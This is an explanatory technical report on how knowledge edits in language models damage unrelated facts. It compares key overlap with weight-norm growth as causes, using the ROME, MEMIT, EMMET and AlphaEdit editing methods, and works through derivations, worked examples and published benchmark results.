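# Telling key overlap from weight-norm growth as the cause of damage from knowledge edits

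## Knowledge edits, spillover and the terms needed

Knowledge editing changes a fact that a language model has learned. It directly alters a small part of the model's weights, without retraining the model. Developers can use it to update outdated facts, and researchers use it to study where models store what they know. An edit often changes other answers as well. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an edit to a model's first layer that makes French the native language of the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky. The edited model also gives French as the native language of the dissident writer Vladimir Bukovsky, who was not part of the edit. Both men were native speakers of Russian.

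Damage of this kind has two common explanations. The first is overlap, where the two names produce nearly the same vector inside the model, so a change in what the model returns for Mayakovsky also changes what it returns for Bukovsky. The second is growth, where editing enlarges the altered weights until the edited layer's output overwhelms the rest of the network's contribution, and the model gets Bukovsky's native language wrong along with much else. After a single edit, overlap is the more likely cause, because one edit normally adds little to the size of a weight matrix. After a thousand edits, the cause is much harder to identify, because each edit could have overlapped with Bukovsky's vector and may also have made the weights a little larger.

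Here, an edit is one change to a model's weights meant to replace one stored fact with another. Spillover is any change the edit causes in facts or abilities it was not meant to affect, and a bystander fact is an unedited fact that researchers test for spillover. Some knock-on changes are wanted. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of changing a person's team, which should also change the facts that depend on the team but not the person's nationality. In this example, only a change in nationality would be spillover.

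### The edited matrix as a store of keys and values

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream:

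hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l, aₗ is the attention output and mₗ is the MLP output. Layer normalization rescales a copy of the stream vector to a standard size before it enters each module, so the module's output depends on the vector's direction and hardly at all on its length.

The MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the normalized vector into a longer vector k. The second, W, turns k into the MLP's output, v = Wk. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in much of this literature, k has 6,400 entries and v has 1,600. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a linear associative memory, in which k is a key that stands for a subject, such as the Space Needle, and v is a value that carries what the model can recall about that subject. These keys and values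 are unrelated to the ones in attention. Every key is multiplied by the whole matrix, so no fact has its own entries in W. Because this multiplication is linear, two nearly identical keys return nearly the same value.

Meng and colleagues found evidence for looking in the MLP using a procedure they call causal tracing. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to stop giving the right answer, then restored one internal vector at a time from an undisturbed run and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the noise cut that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

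Editing methods therefore take the key at the last token of the subject's name, usually averaged over several short texts that end with the name. In the opening example, "Mayakovsky" and "Bukovsky" end in the same letters, so probably in the same token, and by the first layer the model has had little chance to add information from the rest of the name to the vector. Two other pairs that Hu and colleagues found to have near-identical first-layer keys also share endings: Pierre Trabaud with Patrick Rambaud, and Mac OS X 10.1 with Windows 8.1. Hu and colleagues take such pairs to be closely related pieces of knowledge, but a shared ending looks like the simpler explanation. Although the example illustrates overlap clearly, it is a poor guide to how common overlap is, because most edits go into later layers.

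### Writing an edit

Locate-then-edit methods choose a layer and then work in two steps. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these steps with the false statement that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore.

The first step uses gradient descent, the optimization method used to train models, to find a target value vₑ without changing the weights. When this vector replaces the MLP's output at the last token of "Malaysia", the model continues "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". The original version of this search puts random text before the prompt, so that the value works in more than one context, and penalizes changes in how the model completes "Malaysia is a". The edit residual, δ = vₑ − Wkₑ, is the difference between the target value and the matrix's current output for the edited key kₑ.

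The second step changes W so that kₑ returns vₑ while other keys return nearly what they did before. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. In the form that Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, give it, the task is to minimize ‖ΔW K‖² subject to ΔW kₑ = δ, where the columns of K are a large sample of keys to preserve. Write C = KKᵀ for the second-moment matrix of those keys. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives ΔW C = Λkₑᵀ for some vector Λ, and the constraint then fixes Λ. The result is the rank-one update:

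ΔW = δ (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The residual δ sets the direction in which the output moves. The row vector (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ multiplies each incoming key and determines how strongly that key triggers the move. The denominator scales the update so that the edited key's output changes by exactly δ. The update is "rank one", meaning that every key's output moves along the line of δ and only the amount differs. For a bystander key k, that amount, as a multiple of δ, is the key overlap, p = (kₑᵀC⁻¹k)/(kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ).

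A two-dimensional example shows the effect of C⁻¹. Suppose the sampled keys are large along the first axis and small along the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let kₑ = (1, 1). Then C⁻¹kₑ = (0.01, 1) and the denominator is 1.01. A bystander with key (1, 0) receives about 1% of the residual, and one with key (0, 1) receives about 99%. Without C⁻¹, each would receive half. The formula shifts the edit toward directions in which other keys usually have small components, so a bystander whose key lies in one of those directions receives nearly the full change.

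Nobody can list the keys for everything a model knows, so editors estimate C from ordinary text. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual sample as 100,000 randomly chosen facts from Wikipedia. That is far more than the 6,400 independent keys that C needs to be invertible in GPT-2 XL. Even so, C protects the model's knowledge only on average over the sample.

### Superposition and weight norm

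Superposition is the usual explanation for why keys for unrelated facts would overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input with its own direction in the vector space. A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Because these directions are not fully orthogonal, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. In one of the paper's toy networks, five features share two dimensions, with their directions forming a pentagon, but only when each feature is rare enough.

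Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. In large language models, it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact" (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Key overlap is better established because anyone with access to the weights can compute it. But keys can overlap for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions, such as a shared last token, so finding overlap does not establish superposition.

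The growth explanation is about the size of the edited matrix, which this report measures with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 5. Weight norm here means the Frobenius norm of the edited matrix, and the norm ratio is the weight norm after n edits divided by its value before any edit. Both measures reduce millions of entries to one number and contain no information about direction.

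### Four editors, and two ways of applying them

Four methods account for most of the evidence:

- ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues, writes one fact into one layer with the formula above.
- MEMIT solves for thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022).
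- EMMET, from Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, extends ROME to many facts at once and still requires every new value to hold exactly.
- AlphaEdit, from Fang and colleagues, adds null-space projection: it restricts the update to directions that the sampled keys do not use.

MEMIT drops the exact constraint. It minimizes a sum of two errors, one on the new facts and one on the preserved keys, which gives

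ΔW = R Kₑᵀ (λC + KₑKₑᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of Kₑ are the edited keys, the columns of R are their residuals, and λ sets how much preservation counts. For a single fact in a single layer this reduces to the ROME update multiplied by s/(λ + s), with s = kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ. The direction is the same and the step is shorter, so an argument about key overlap in ROME carries over to MEMIT with little change.

Sequential editing applies edits one after another, computing each from the weights left by the previous edit. Batch editing solves for many edits at once, starting from the original weights. Published experiments often mix the two. For example, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues apply their 10,000 "sequential edits" in batches of 100, so they update the weights only 100 times. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by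 recording both the number of editing operations and the number of facts in each. The two methods can give very different results. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both fail after about 2,000 sequential edits, a breakdown known as collapse, while batch editing still works at 10,000.

### Benchmarks and scores

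Two datasets supply most of the test facts. zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a question-answering dataset in which each record pairs a fact with a rephrased question and an unrelated question. Meng, Bau and colleagues built CounterFact to test ROME. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to edit into the model, to which the unedited model assigns low probability, along with two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighboring subjects. The original answer is true for those subjects, so the edit should not change the model's answer to these prompts.

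Efficacy is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt used to make them, and the paraphrase score is the same share on reworded prompts. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. On zsRE, it succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

The locality score, also called specificity or neighborhood score, is meant to be the share of bystander facts that the model answers as before, but in practice benchmarks measure something looser. After an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball, a CounterFact-style test prompts the model for Kobe Bryant's sport and counts a success if "basketball" is more probable than "baseball". The test doesn't detect any other wrong answer. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 78.1% on such prompts, so scores should be compared with that baseline rather than with 100%. A model choosing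 between the two answers at random would score 50%.

The zsRE version compares the model's answer with a reference answer for an unrelated question, and it can miss serious damage. When Meng, Bau and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on each new fact, locality fell only from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE, but from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, found part of the reason by testing Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any edit. Its answers matched the reference on only about 33% of 2,000 sampled zsRE questions. A common token-by-token score gave the model 40.6% on questions where its answer matched the reference and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly depended on whether the model knew the fact. They propose comparing the model's output probabilities before and after the edit, without a reference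 answer.

None of these scores measures abilities such as reasoning or summarizing. To measure those, researchers test the edited model on general tasks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. In the 2025 paper, Gupta and colleagues run MMLU and five shorter language tasks after every 1,000 edits, so changes in general ability can be compared with the scores for individual facts.

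## How key overlap and weight-norm growth are each said to cause damage

The overlap explanation follows algebraically from the edit formula, but it is still unclear how much of the damage it accounts for. The growth explanation combines three claims: longer residuals make every disturbance larger, edited layers outweigh the others, and large weights make later edits even larger. The evidence for these claims differs, so they are best judged separately.

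### The interference sum

Suppose an editor makes n sequential edits to one matrix with the rank-one formula. Edit i has key kᵢ and residual δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ, and it adds one term to the matrix:

Wₙ = W₀ + Σᵢ δᵢ (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

Multiplying both sides by a bystander's key k gives the result that Hu and colleagues derived:

Wₙk − W₀k = Σᵢ p(kᵢ, k) δᵢ

The left side is the total change in the bystander's value. The right side adds up the residuals of all n edits, each multiplied by its key overlap with the bystander. The equation is exact if all the edits go into one layer, because the bystander's key depends only on weights that come before the edited matrix, so it doesn't change. An editor such as MEMIT changes several layers, and the sum leaves out how its edits to the lower layers alter the keys that reach the higher ones.

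The same algebra describes how later edits affect earlier ones. Right after edit j, the matrix returns exactly vⱼ for that edit's key, but by the end of the sequence it returns vⱼ plus the overlap-weighted residuals of edits j+1 to n. The first edit is therefore exposed to the most interference and the last edit to none.

For example, if C = I, then p is kₑᵀk/kₑᵀkₑ. Suppose the edited key is (1, 0) and the residual has length 2. A bystander with key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6, so its value moves by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A bystander with key (0, 1) has an overlap of 0, so its value does not change, however long the residual is.

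### Overlap as an inner product after whitening

Real keys are much longer in some directions than in others, so C is far from the identity. The example still applies after a change of coordinates. Define k̃ = C^(−1/2)k. Then

p(kₑ, k) = (k̃ₑ · k̃) / (k̃ₑ · k̃ₑ)

The transformation is called whitening because it makes the second-moment matrix of the sampled keys the identity, C^(−1/2)KKᵀC^(−1/2) = I. In the new coordinates, the keys are equally spread in every direction, and p is an ordinary inner product divided by the squared length of the edited key.

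So p equals the cosine of the angle between the whitened keys multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, ‖k̃‖/‖k̃ₑ‖. It can be negative or exceed 1, and it depends on which of the two facts the editor changes. In GPT-2 Large, Hu and colleagues found an overlap of 0.87 between Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 in one direction and 0.71 in the other.

Raw keys can differ from whitened keys in how similar they appear. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues found that the angles between whitened keys cluster around 90 degrees, while the angles between raw keys do not. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports that raw keys for different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are already close to orthogonal, with an average cosine of about 0.04. The two results come from different models and probably from different layers, since editors rarely change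 the last one. Liu, Si and colleagues conclude that C⁻¹ is unnecessary for protecting unrelated facts. But the average could still be 0.04 if a few pairs had nearly identical keys, and those pairs are most at risk.

They also found a drawback to whitening. Keys for the same subject in differently worded prompts had cosines of 0.88 to 0.92, but C⁻¹ magnified the small differences between them. When several edits concerned one subject, rewording the prompt shifted the edit's output by an average of 26.1 with C⁻¹ and 17.4 with the identity matrix instead. The edited answers held only for shifts up to about 23.3. Because raw cosines can miss both kinds of problem, p should be computed with the same C that the editor used.

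### How much keys overlap in practice

Hu and colleagues measured p in eleven unedited models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J, three sizes of Pythia (a family of open research models), Llama-2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed p in every layer for every pair of 128 CounterFact facts that all the models complete correctly, estimating C from Wikipedia text.

Every layer of every model contained overlapping pairs. The values of p have a mean of zero, with a sharp peak there and heavy tails, so most pairs hardly overlap and a few overlap a great deal. Hu and colleagues summarize this with kurtosis, which is high when rare extreme values account for much of a distribution's spread (a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3). Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size within each family, and it was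 higher in early layers than in late ones. They interpret higher kurtosis as weaker superposition and conclude that larger models store facts with less interference.

Some overlap is unavoidable when keys outnumber dimensions. In the 6,400 dimensions of a GPT-2 XL key, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.0125 (1/√6,400), so small non-zero values of p are unsurprising. The heavy tail is more informative, because random directions would not produce it.

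Kurtosis is a poor measure of how much interference to expect, though. Doubling every value of p would double the interference but leave kurtosis unchanged. A few near-duplicates can also make kurtosis very high. In GPT-J's first layer, 14 of the 16,256 off-diagonal entries equal 1.00, and the next highest is 0.13. If the other entries were all zero, the kurtosis would be about 1,160. The 14 entries are seven pairs counted in both directions. One pair is the University of Washington with itself, because the sample contains two facts about it. Two others are Croatia with the Independent State of Croatia, and Afghanistan with the Kingdom of Afghanistan.

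The sizes of the overlaps support the trend better. In the first layer, the twentieth-highest overlap is 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. The same lists are further evidence that high overlap in this layer comes from shared endings rather than related facts. In GPT-2 Large, Honda S2000 overlaps with Windows 2000 at 0.41, and the Honda CBX motorcycle overlaps with the video game Final Fantasy X at 0.37.

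### From overlap to damage

In the published 2025 version of their paper, Hu and colleagues call superposition "the fundamental reason for the failure of lifelong editing". They argue that if p were zero for every pair, the interference sum would vanish and edits would not affect any other facts. This is correct for edits to a single layer, where a bystander's value can move only if there is overlap. The argument doesn't establish how far the value moves after a given number of edits, or how far it has to move before the answer changes.

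In their one editing experiment, they edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and tracked its confidence in unrelated facts, which fell until the model forgot them. Weight-norm growth could have produced the same decline, so this experiment doesn't settle the question either.

The clearest evidence that overlap causes damage comes from pairs of edits to one subject. Because keys come from subjects' names, the two edits have nearly the same key and p is close to 1. The second edit then overwrites the value the first stored. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) tested this by editing pairs of facts in GPT-J with MEMIT. When both facts concerned the same subject, the cosine between their keys approached 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. Growth is an unlikely explanation because two edits add so little to the weights. But this is the most extreme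 overlap possible, and most bystanders have a p close to zero.

For those bystanders, damage depends on how many small terms add up. Hu and colleagues expect interference to accumulate linearly. The squared length of the sum shows when it would:

‖Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ‖² = Σᵢ pᵢ²‖δᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢpⱼ (δᵢ · δⱼ)

If the overlaps vary in sign and the residuals point in unrelated directions, the second sum averages out to about zero and the displacement grows only as the square root of the number of edits. With overlaps of ±0.01 and residuals of length 1, a thousand edits would move a bystander's value by about 0.3, or by 10 if every term pointed the same way. Hu and colleagues found that p averages zero, so the displacement would grow linearly only if something else made the terms line up.

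Key overlap could do more damage when the edits also push in a shared direction. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studied a small network that learns new facts by fine-tuning, where all keys have a component in common. When the new answers all came from one half of the vocabulary, training pushed the answer to every fact toward that half, and the old facts collapsed. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the pushes largely canceled and the collapse mostly disappeared. The keys overlapped in both cases, but the damage depended on whether the errors pointed the same way.

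Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for knowledge edits in *DeltaEdit*. In GPT-2 XL, they found that average key overlap between edits was much lower with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, but AlphaEdit's performance still declined as edits accumulated. They conclude that overlap between residuals also matters and that editing methods have neglected it. However, their average keeps the signs of the individual overlaps, so large positive and negative values could cancel. The result shows that a low average is not enough to prevent damage, but key overlap could still have caused the decline.

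A value can also move a long way without producing the edit's target answer. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used ROME at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B to edit facts in English, then tested the same facts in other languages. They derived the same coefficient p to measure how much of an English edit reaches the translated fact. They then trained the model to give translations more similar keys and repeated the test. In the table, success means efficacy on CounterFact.

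| Language tested | Overlap before training | Overlap after training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

Overlap rose sharply in all four languages, but success rose clearly in only two and fell in German. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the residual, because the change needed in the other language is mostly perpendicular to the change the English edit makes. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a separate language-understanding test by 4 to 8 points, so overlap wasn't the only thing that changed. Damaging a bystander is easier than transferring an edit, because any move away from the right answer is enough. Even so, a high p predicts a large displacement more reliably than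 it predicts a wrong answer.

### Longer residuals

The simplest version of the growth explanation accepts the interference sum but focuses on the size of the residuals in it instead of the key overlap. Doubling every residual with the same keys doubles every bystander's displacement. It also doubles the size of each update, which for C = I is ‖ΔW‖ = ‖δ‖/‖kₑ‖. A bystander with zero overlap is still unaffected, so this version adds to the overlap explanation rather than competing with it.

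Some evidence suggests that editors write longer residuals than they need. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that unedited Llama-3-8B assigns an average probability of 0.49 to the correct answers for facts it knows. After an edit, it assigned the new answer an average probability of 0.99 with EMMET, 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.75 with AlphaEdit. The search for a target value evidently continues well after the new answer is the most likely one. This probably lengthens the residual, although these figures measure probability rather than length.

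Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, provide more direct evidence. They ranked 4,000 CounterFact edits by the size of the change MEMIT would make to the original model for each one, then applied the edits in different orders. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase and locality scores. After 300 edits with MEMIT, it was 85.9 in the dataset's own order, 84.9 with the smallest changes first and 51.5 with the largest first. AlphaEdit showed the same pattern after 1,500 edits, scoring 81.8, 82.8 and 54.7 for the same three orders.

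The experiment therefore supports a link between larger edits and more damage per edit, but it does not isolate size as the cause. At those points the runs had applied different sets of facts, and the facts that need large changes may also have keys that overlap more with other keys.

### Edited layers that dominate the residual stream

A different claim concerns the balance between layers. The final residual stream is the token's initial vector h₀ plus the outputs of all L layers:

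h_L = h₀ + Σₗ aₗ + Σₗ mₗ

This is the sum c·a + b, where a is the original output of the edited layers, c is the factor by which editing enlarges it, and b is everything else. As c grows and b stays fixed, the sum's direction approaches that of a. Layer normalization then rescales the whole vector to its usual size, which shrinks b's contribution. A model could therefore get a bystander fact wrong even if the layers that supply the right answer still work. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues call the effect "importance hacking" because they think the enlarged outputs also help edits succeed by overriding what the other layers contribute.

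To measure it, they made 10,000 edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama-3-8B and ran the model on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. They recorded the norm of each module's output as a share of the total across all modules. Layer 8's share rose from 1% to 7% with AlphaEdit and to almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the edited layers together accounted for 85% of the total. The norms of the edited matrices roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT.

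After the MEMIT edits, layer 8 produced more than twice as much output, by this measure, as all the unedited modules together. Relative to the unedited modules, its output appears to have grown far more than its weights did. One possible reason is that the weights added by editing respond unusually strongly to the keys in ordinary text, which would be a form of overlap. Alternatively, the unedited modules may have produced less output.

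Dominance does not seem necessary for the loss of bystander facts. Layer 8 of Llama-3-8B dominated the stream far less with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, but CounterFact locality after 10,000 edits was almost equally poor, at 52.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.3% with MEMIT, both close to the chance level of 50%. Dominance may help explain why MEMIT breaks down more completely, since AlphaEdit retained more of its edits, with an efficacy of 72.7% against 49.7%. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues present the harm from dominance as a hypothesis, which they test by adding a norm penalty.

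*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), a companion report, seems at first to contradict their measurements. Gupta, Fang and colleagues edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL with ROME, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the model, and measured the length of the residual stream itself after each layer. Up to layer 17, the length was the same as before editing. In later layers it fell as edits accumulated, and after 2,000 edits the length at layer 40 was only about half the original.

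The two findings are compatible because an edited layer's share of the output can rise while the length of the running total falls. Suppose an edited layer contributes 2 units to the stream and the other modules contribute 98, all in the same direction. If editing raises the layer's contribution to 6 and lowers the others' to 44, the stream's length falls from 100 to 50 while the layer's share rises from 2% to 12%. Gupta, Fang and colleagues reconcile the results this way, saying that the edited layers' outputs grow while those of later layers shrink. The reported figures come from different models, editors and numbers of edits, so they can't be combined in one calculation.

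The shrinking stream undermines the simple argument for dominance, which assumed that b stays fixed. If b were fixed, a large enough increase in the edited output would make the stream longer. A shorter stream means that later modules add less, or that the edited output partly cancels what was already there. Later layers may therefore fail because they receive unfamiliar input, as well as because the larger edited output outweighs theirs.

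Gupta, Fang and colleagues found other signs of unfamiliar input. They trained simple classifiers on the unedited model to tell which of two layers a stream vector came from, and these were almost always right. On the edited model, accuracy fell for vectors from the layers just after the edited one, and after 2,000 edits the classifiers assigned some of these vectors to the wrong layer. This shows that the vectors moved into a different region, but either many small overlaps or a few very large outputs could have moved them there.

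They also found that weight growth is not harmful in itself. When developers continued to train Llama-2-7B on 20 billion tokens of Python code, or fine-tuned it on programming questions, the norms of its attention and MLP matrices also rose, but without comparable damage. Gupta, Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary training enlarges all the matrices together, while editing enlarges only a few. If so, the edited matrix's norm matters only relative to the rest of the network.

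### A feedback loop between weights and values

The remaining version explains why growth might speed up. Liu, Zhu and colleagues start from an exact formula for how one edit changes the weight norm. With C = I, edit n adds ΔW = δkᵀ/‖k‖², where δ = v_new − v_old and v_old = Wₙ₋₁k. Expanding the square gives

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + ‖ΔW‖² + 2⟨Wₙ₋₁, ΔW⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The second term equals ‖δ‖²/‖k‖², and the third equals 2(δ · v_old)/‖k‖². Since v_new = v_old + δ, the quantity ‖δ‖² + 2(δ · v_old) is ‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖². The result is

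‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

The norm rises when the new value is longer than the old one and falls when it is shorter. In the earlier example, the edited key was (1, 0) and the residual had length 2. Suppose the old value was (3, 0). A new value of (5, 0) raises the squared norm by 16, a new value of (3, 2) raises it by 4, and a new value of (1, 0) lowers it by 8. The bystander with an overlap of 0.6 moves by 1.2 in all three cases.

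In practice, the norm nearly always rises. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that it rose throughout 2,000 edits with each of four editors on GPT-2 XL. A simple geometric explanation is that, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a residual is likely to be nearly perpendicular to the old value unless something aligns them, and adding a perpendicular residual always makes the value longer.

Steady growth of this kind is not yet a feedback loop. If residuals keep the same length and stay perpendicular to the old values, each edit adds about the same amount to the squared norm, so the norm grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits. For exponential growth, the gap between new and old values has to widen as the weights grow. Liu, Zhu and colleagues express this with two straight-line approximations, averaged over edits:

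‖v_new‖² ≈ s_new‖W‖² + b_new

‖v_old‖² ≈ s_old‖W‖² + b_old

If the length of the keys also stays roughly constant, so that 1/‖k‖² ≈ κ, substituting these into the formula gives

‖Wₙ‖² ≈ R‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + κ(b_new − b_old), with R = 1 + κ(s_new − s_old)

The squared norm then grows exponentially if s_new is greater than s_old and new values are already longer on average than old ones when editing begins. Small differences are enough, since with R = 1.01 and equal intercepts, the squared norm doubles about every 70 edits.

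In this loop, earlier edits enlarge the matrix W, so it returns longer values for new keys. The search for a target starts from one of these longer values and ends at one that is longer still, and writing that target enlarges W again. Limiting the size of each step doesn't necessarily break the loop, because the next search still starts from an enlarged value. Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead rescale each target to a length measured on the unedited model, and they report that this delays collapse.

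Their measurements fit the conditions. In sequential editing, key lengths varied little, and the squared lengths of both old and new values rose roughly linearly with ‖W‖², with a consistently steeper slope for new values. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm ratio rose almost linearly with the number of edits, as it would under exponential growth. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found a roughly 200-fold rise in the norm of an edited matrix during a long run of edits.

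These fits are stronger evidence of how the norm grows than of what the growth does to the model. In the same runs, editing success fell as the norm ratio rose, but overlap could also have accumulated as more edits were made. A sudden collapse doesn't settle the cause either, because interference that builds up gradually could also end in abrupt failure. Cao and colleagues found that editing success dropped sharply once the interference between edits passed a threshold.

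Liu, Zhu and colleagues show that, with a realistic C, the formula holds after replacing W with WC^(1/2) and k with the whitened key k̃, so it describes the norm of WC^(1/2) rather than the norm of W. Because C = KKᵀ, the square of that norm is the sum of ‖Wkⱼ‖² over the sampled keys, which is the total squared length of the matrix's outputs on ordinary text. In an editor that uses C, the feedback argument is therefore about the size of the edited layer's outputs on ordinary text, and the Frobenius norm of W is only a proxy for that. Anyone testing for the loop should record output lengths on a fixed sample of text, along with the lengths of the old and new values at each edit.

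## Why the two causes are hard to separate

How much a single edit disturbs a bystander's value depends on the product of key overlap and the edit's size, so neither has an effect without the other. After many edits, the two are even harder to separate because overlapping edits can also make the weights grow faster.

### One edit: overlap times size

After one edit, the interference sum that Hu and colleagues derived has a single term. The bystander's value moves by pδ, so the distance it moves is

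‖ΔW k‖ = |p| · ‖δ‖

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the residual had length 2, so a bystander with an overlap of 0.6 moved by 1.2 and one with an overlap of 0 didn't move. If the residual doubles to 4, the first bystander moves by 2.4 and the second still doesn't move. If the residual shrinks to 0.02, even a bystander with an overlap of 1 moves by only 0.02.

It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of the 1.2 came from overlap. Some comparisons can still separate the two causes. All the bystanders of one edit have the same residual, so any difference in how far their values move comes from p. But many experiments compare a model after 100 edits with the same model after 1,000, when both the overlaps and the residuals have changed.

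The size of the weight change also depends on more than the size of the residual. The update direction is u = C⁻¹kₑ/(kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ), so ΔW = δuᵀ and p = u · k. The Frobenius norm of ΔW is then ‖δ‖‖u‖, and ‖u‖ depends on the edited key and on C.

Reducing an edit's overlap with ordinary text can make the weight change larger. In the earlier case where C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and the edited key is (1, 1), using C⁻¹ protects the bystander at (1, 0) but raises ‖u‖ from 0.71 to 0.99, so the weight change for the same residual is about 40% larger.

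### Many edits: overlap also feeds the norm

The total change after n edits is the sum of the updates Δᵢ = δᵢuᵢᵀ. Multiplying the matching entries of two such updates and adding up the products gives (δᵢ · δⱼ)(uᵢ · uⱼ), so

‖Σᵢ Δᵢ‖² = Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖²‖uᵢ‖² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ (δᵢ · δⱼ)(uᵢ · uⱼ)

The first sum contains the size of each edit on its own. The second is positive when edits with similar update directions also have similar residuals. Even slight alignment between updates matters in a long sequence. For example, if 10,000 updates each have norm 1 and the second sum is zero, the total change has norm 100. If the inner product of each pair averages only 0.01, the norm is about 1,005.

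When C = I, uᵢ · uⱼ equals p(kᵢ, kⱼ)/‖kⱼ‖², so overlap between edited keys directly affects the norm. With a realistic C, the norm is less closely tied to overlap. If C again has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, the keys (10, 1) and (10, −1) have zero overlap, but their update directions are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.98. The Frobenius norm therefore depends on interactions between edits that p does not capture.

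Measuring the norm of ΔW C^(1/2) instead, where ΔW is now the total change, removes this mismatch. As with W itself, the square of this norm is a sum over the sampled keys, here of ‖ΔW kⱼ‖². But that sum is both the total squared disturbance across ordinary text, which the overlap explanation is about, and the size of the total change, weighted by how common each direction is. An average over ordinary text therefore can't separate overlap from this kind of size. Comparing individual bystanders can separate them, because overlap determines which bystanders the change disturbs.

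The norm ratio is a cruder measure because it compares only the sizes of two matrices, and a matrix can change without changing size. For example, swapping the 3 and the 4 in the earlier 2-by-2 example leaves the norm at 5. As Gupta, Fang and colleagues point out, an update can lower the norm as well as raise it under the triangle inequality, so the growth they observed was not mathematically inevitable.

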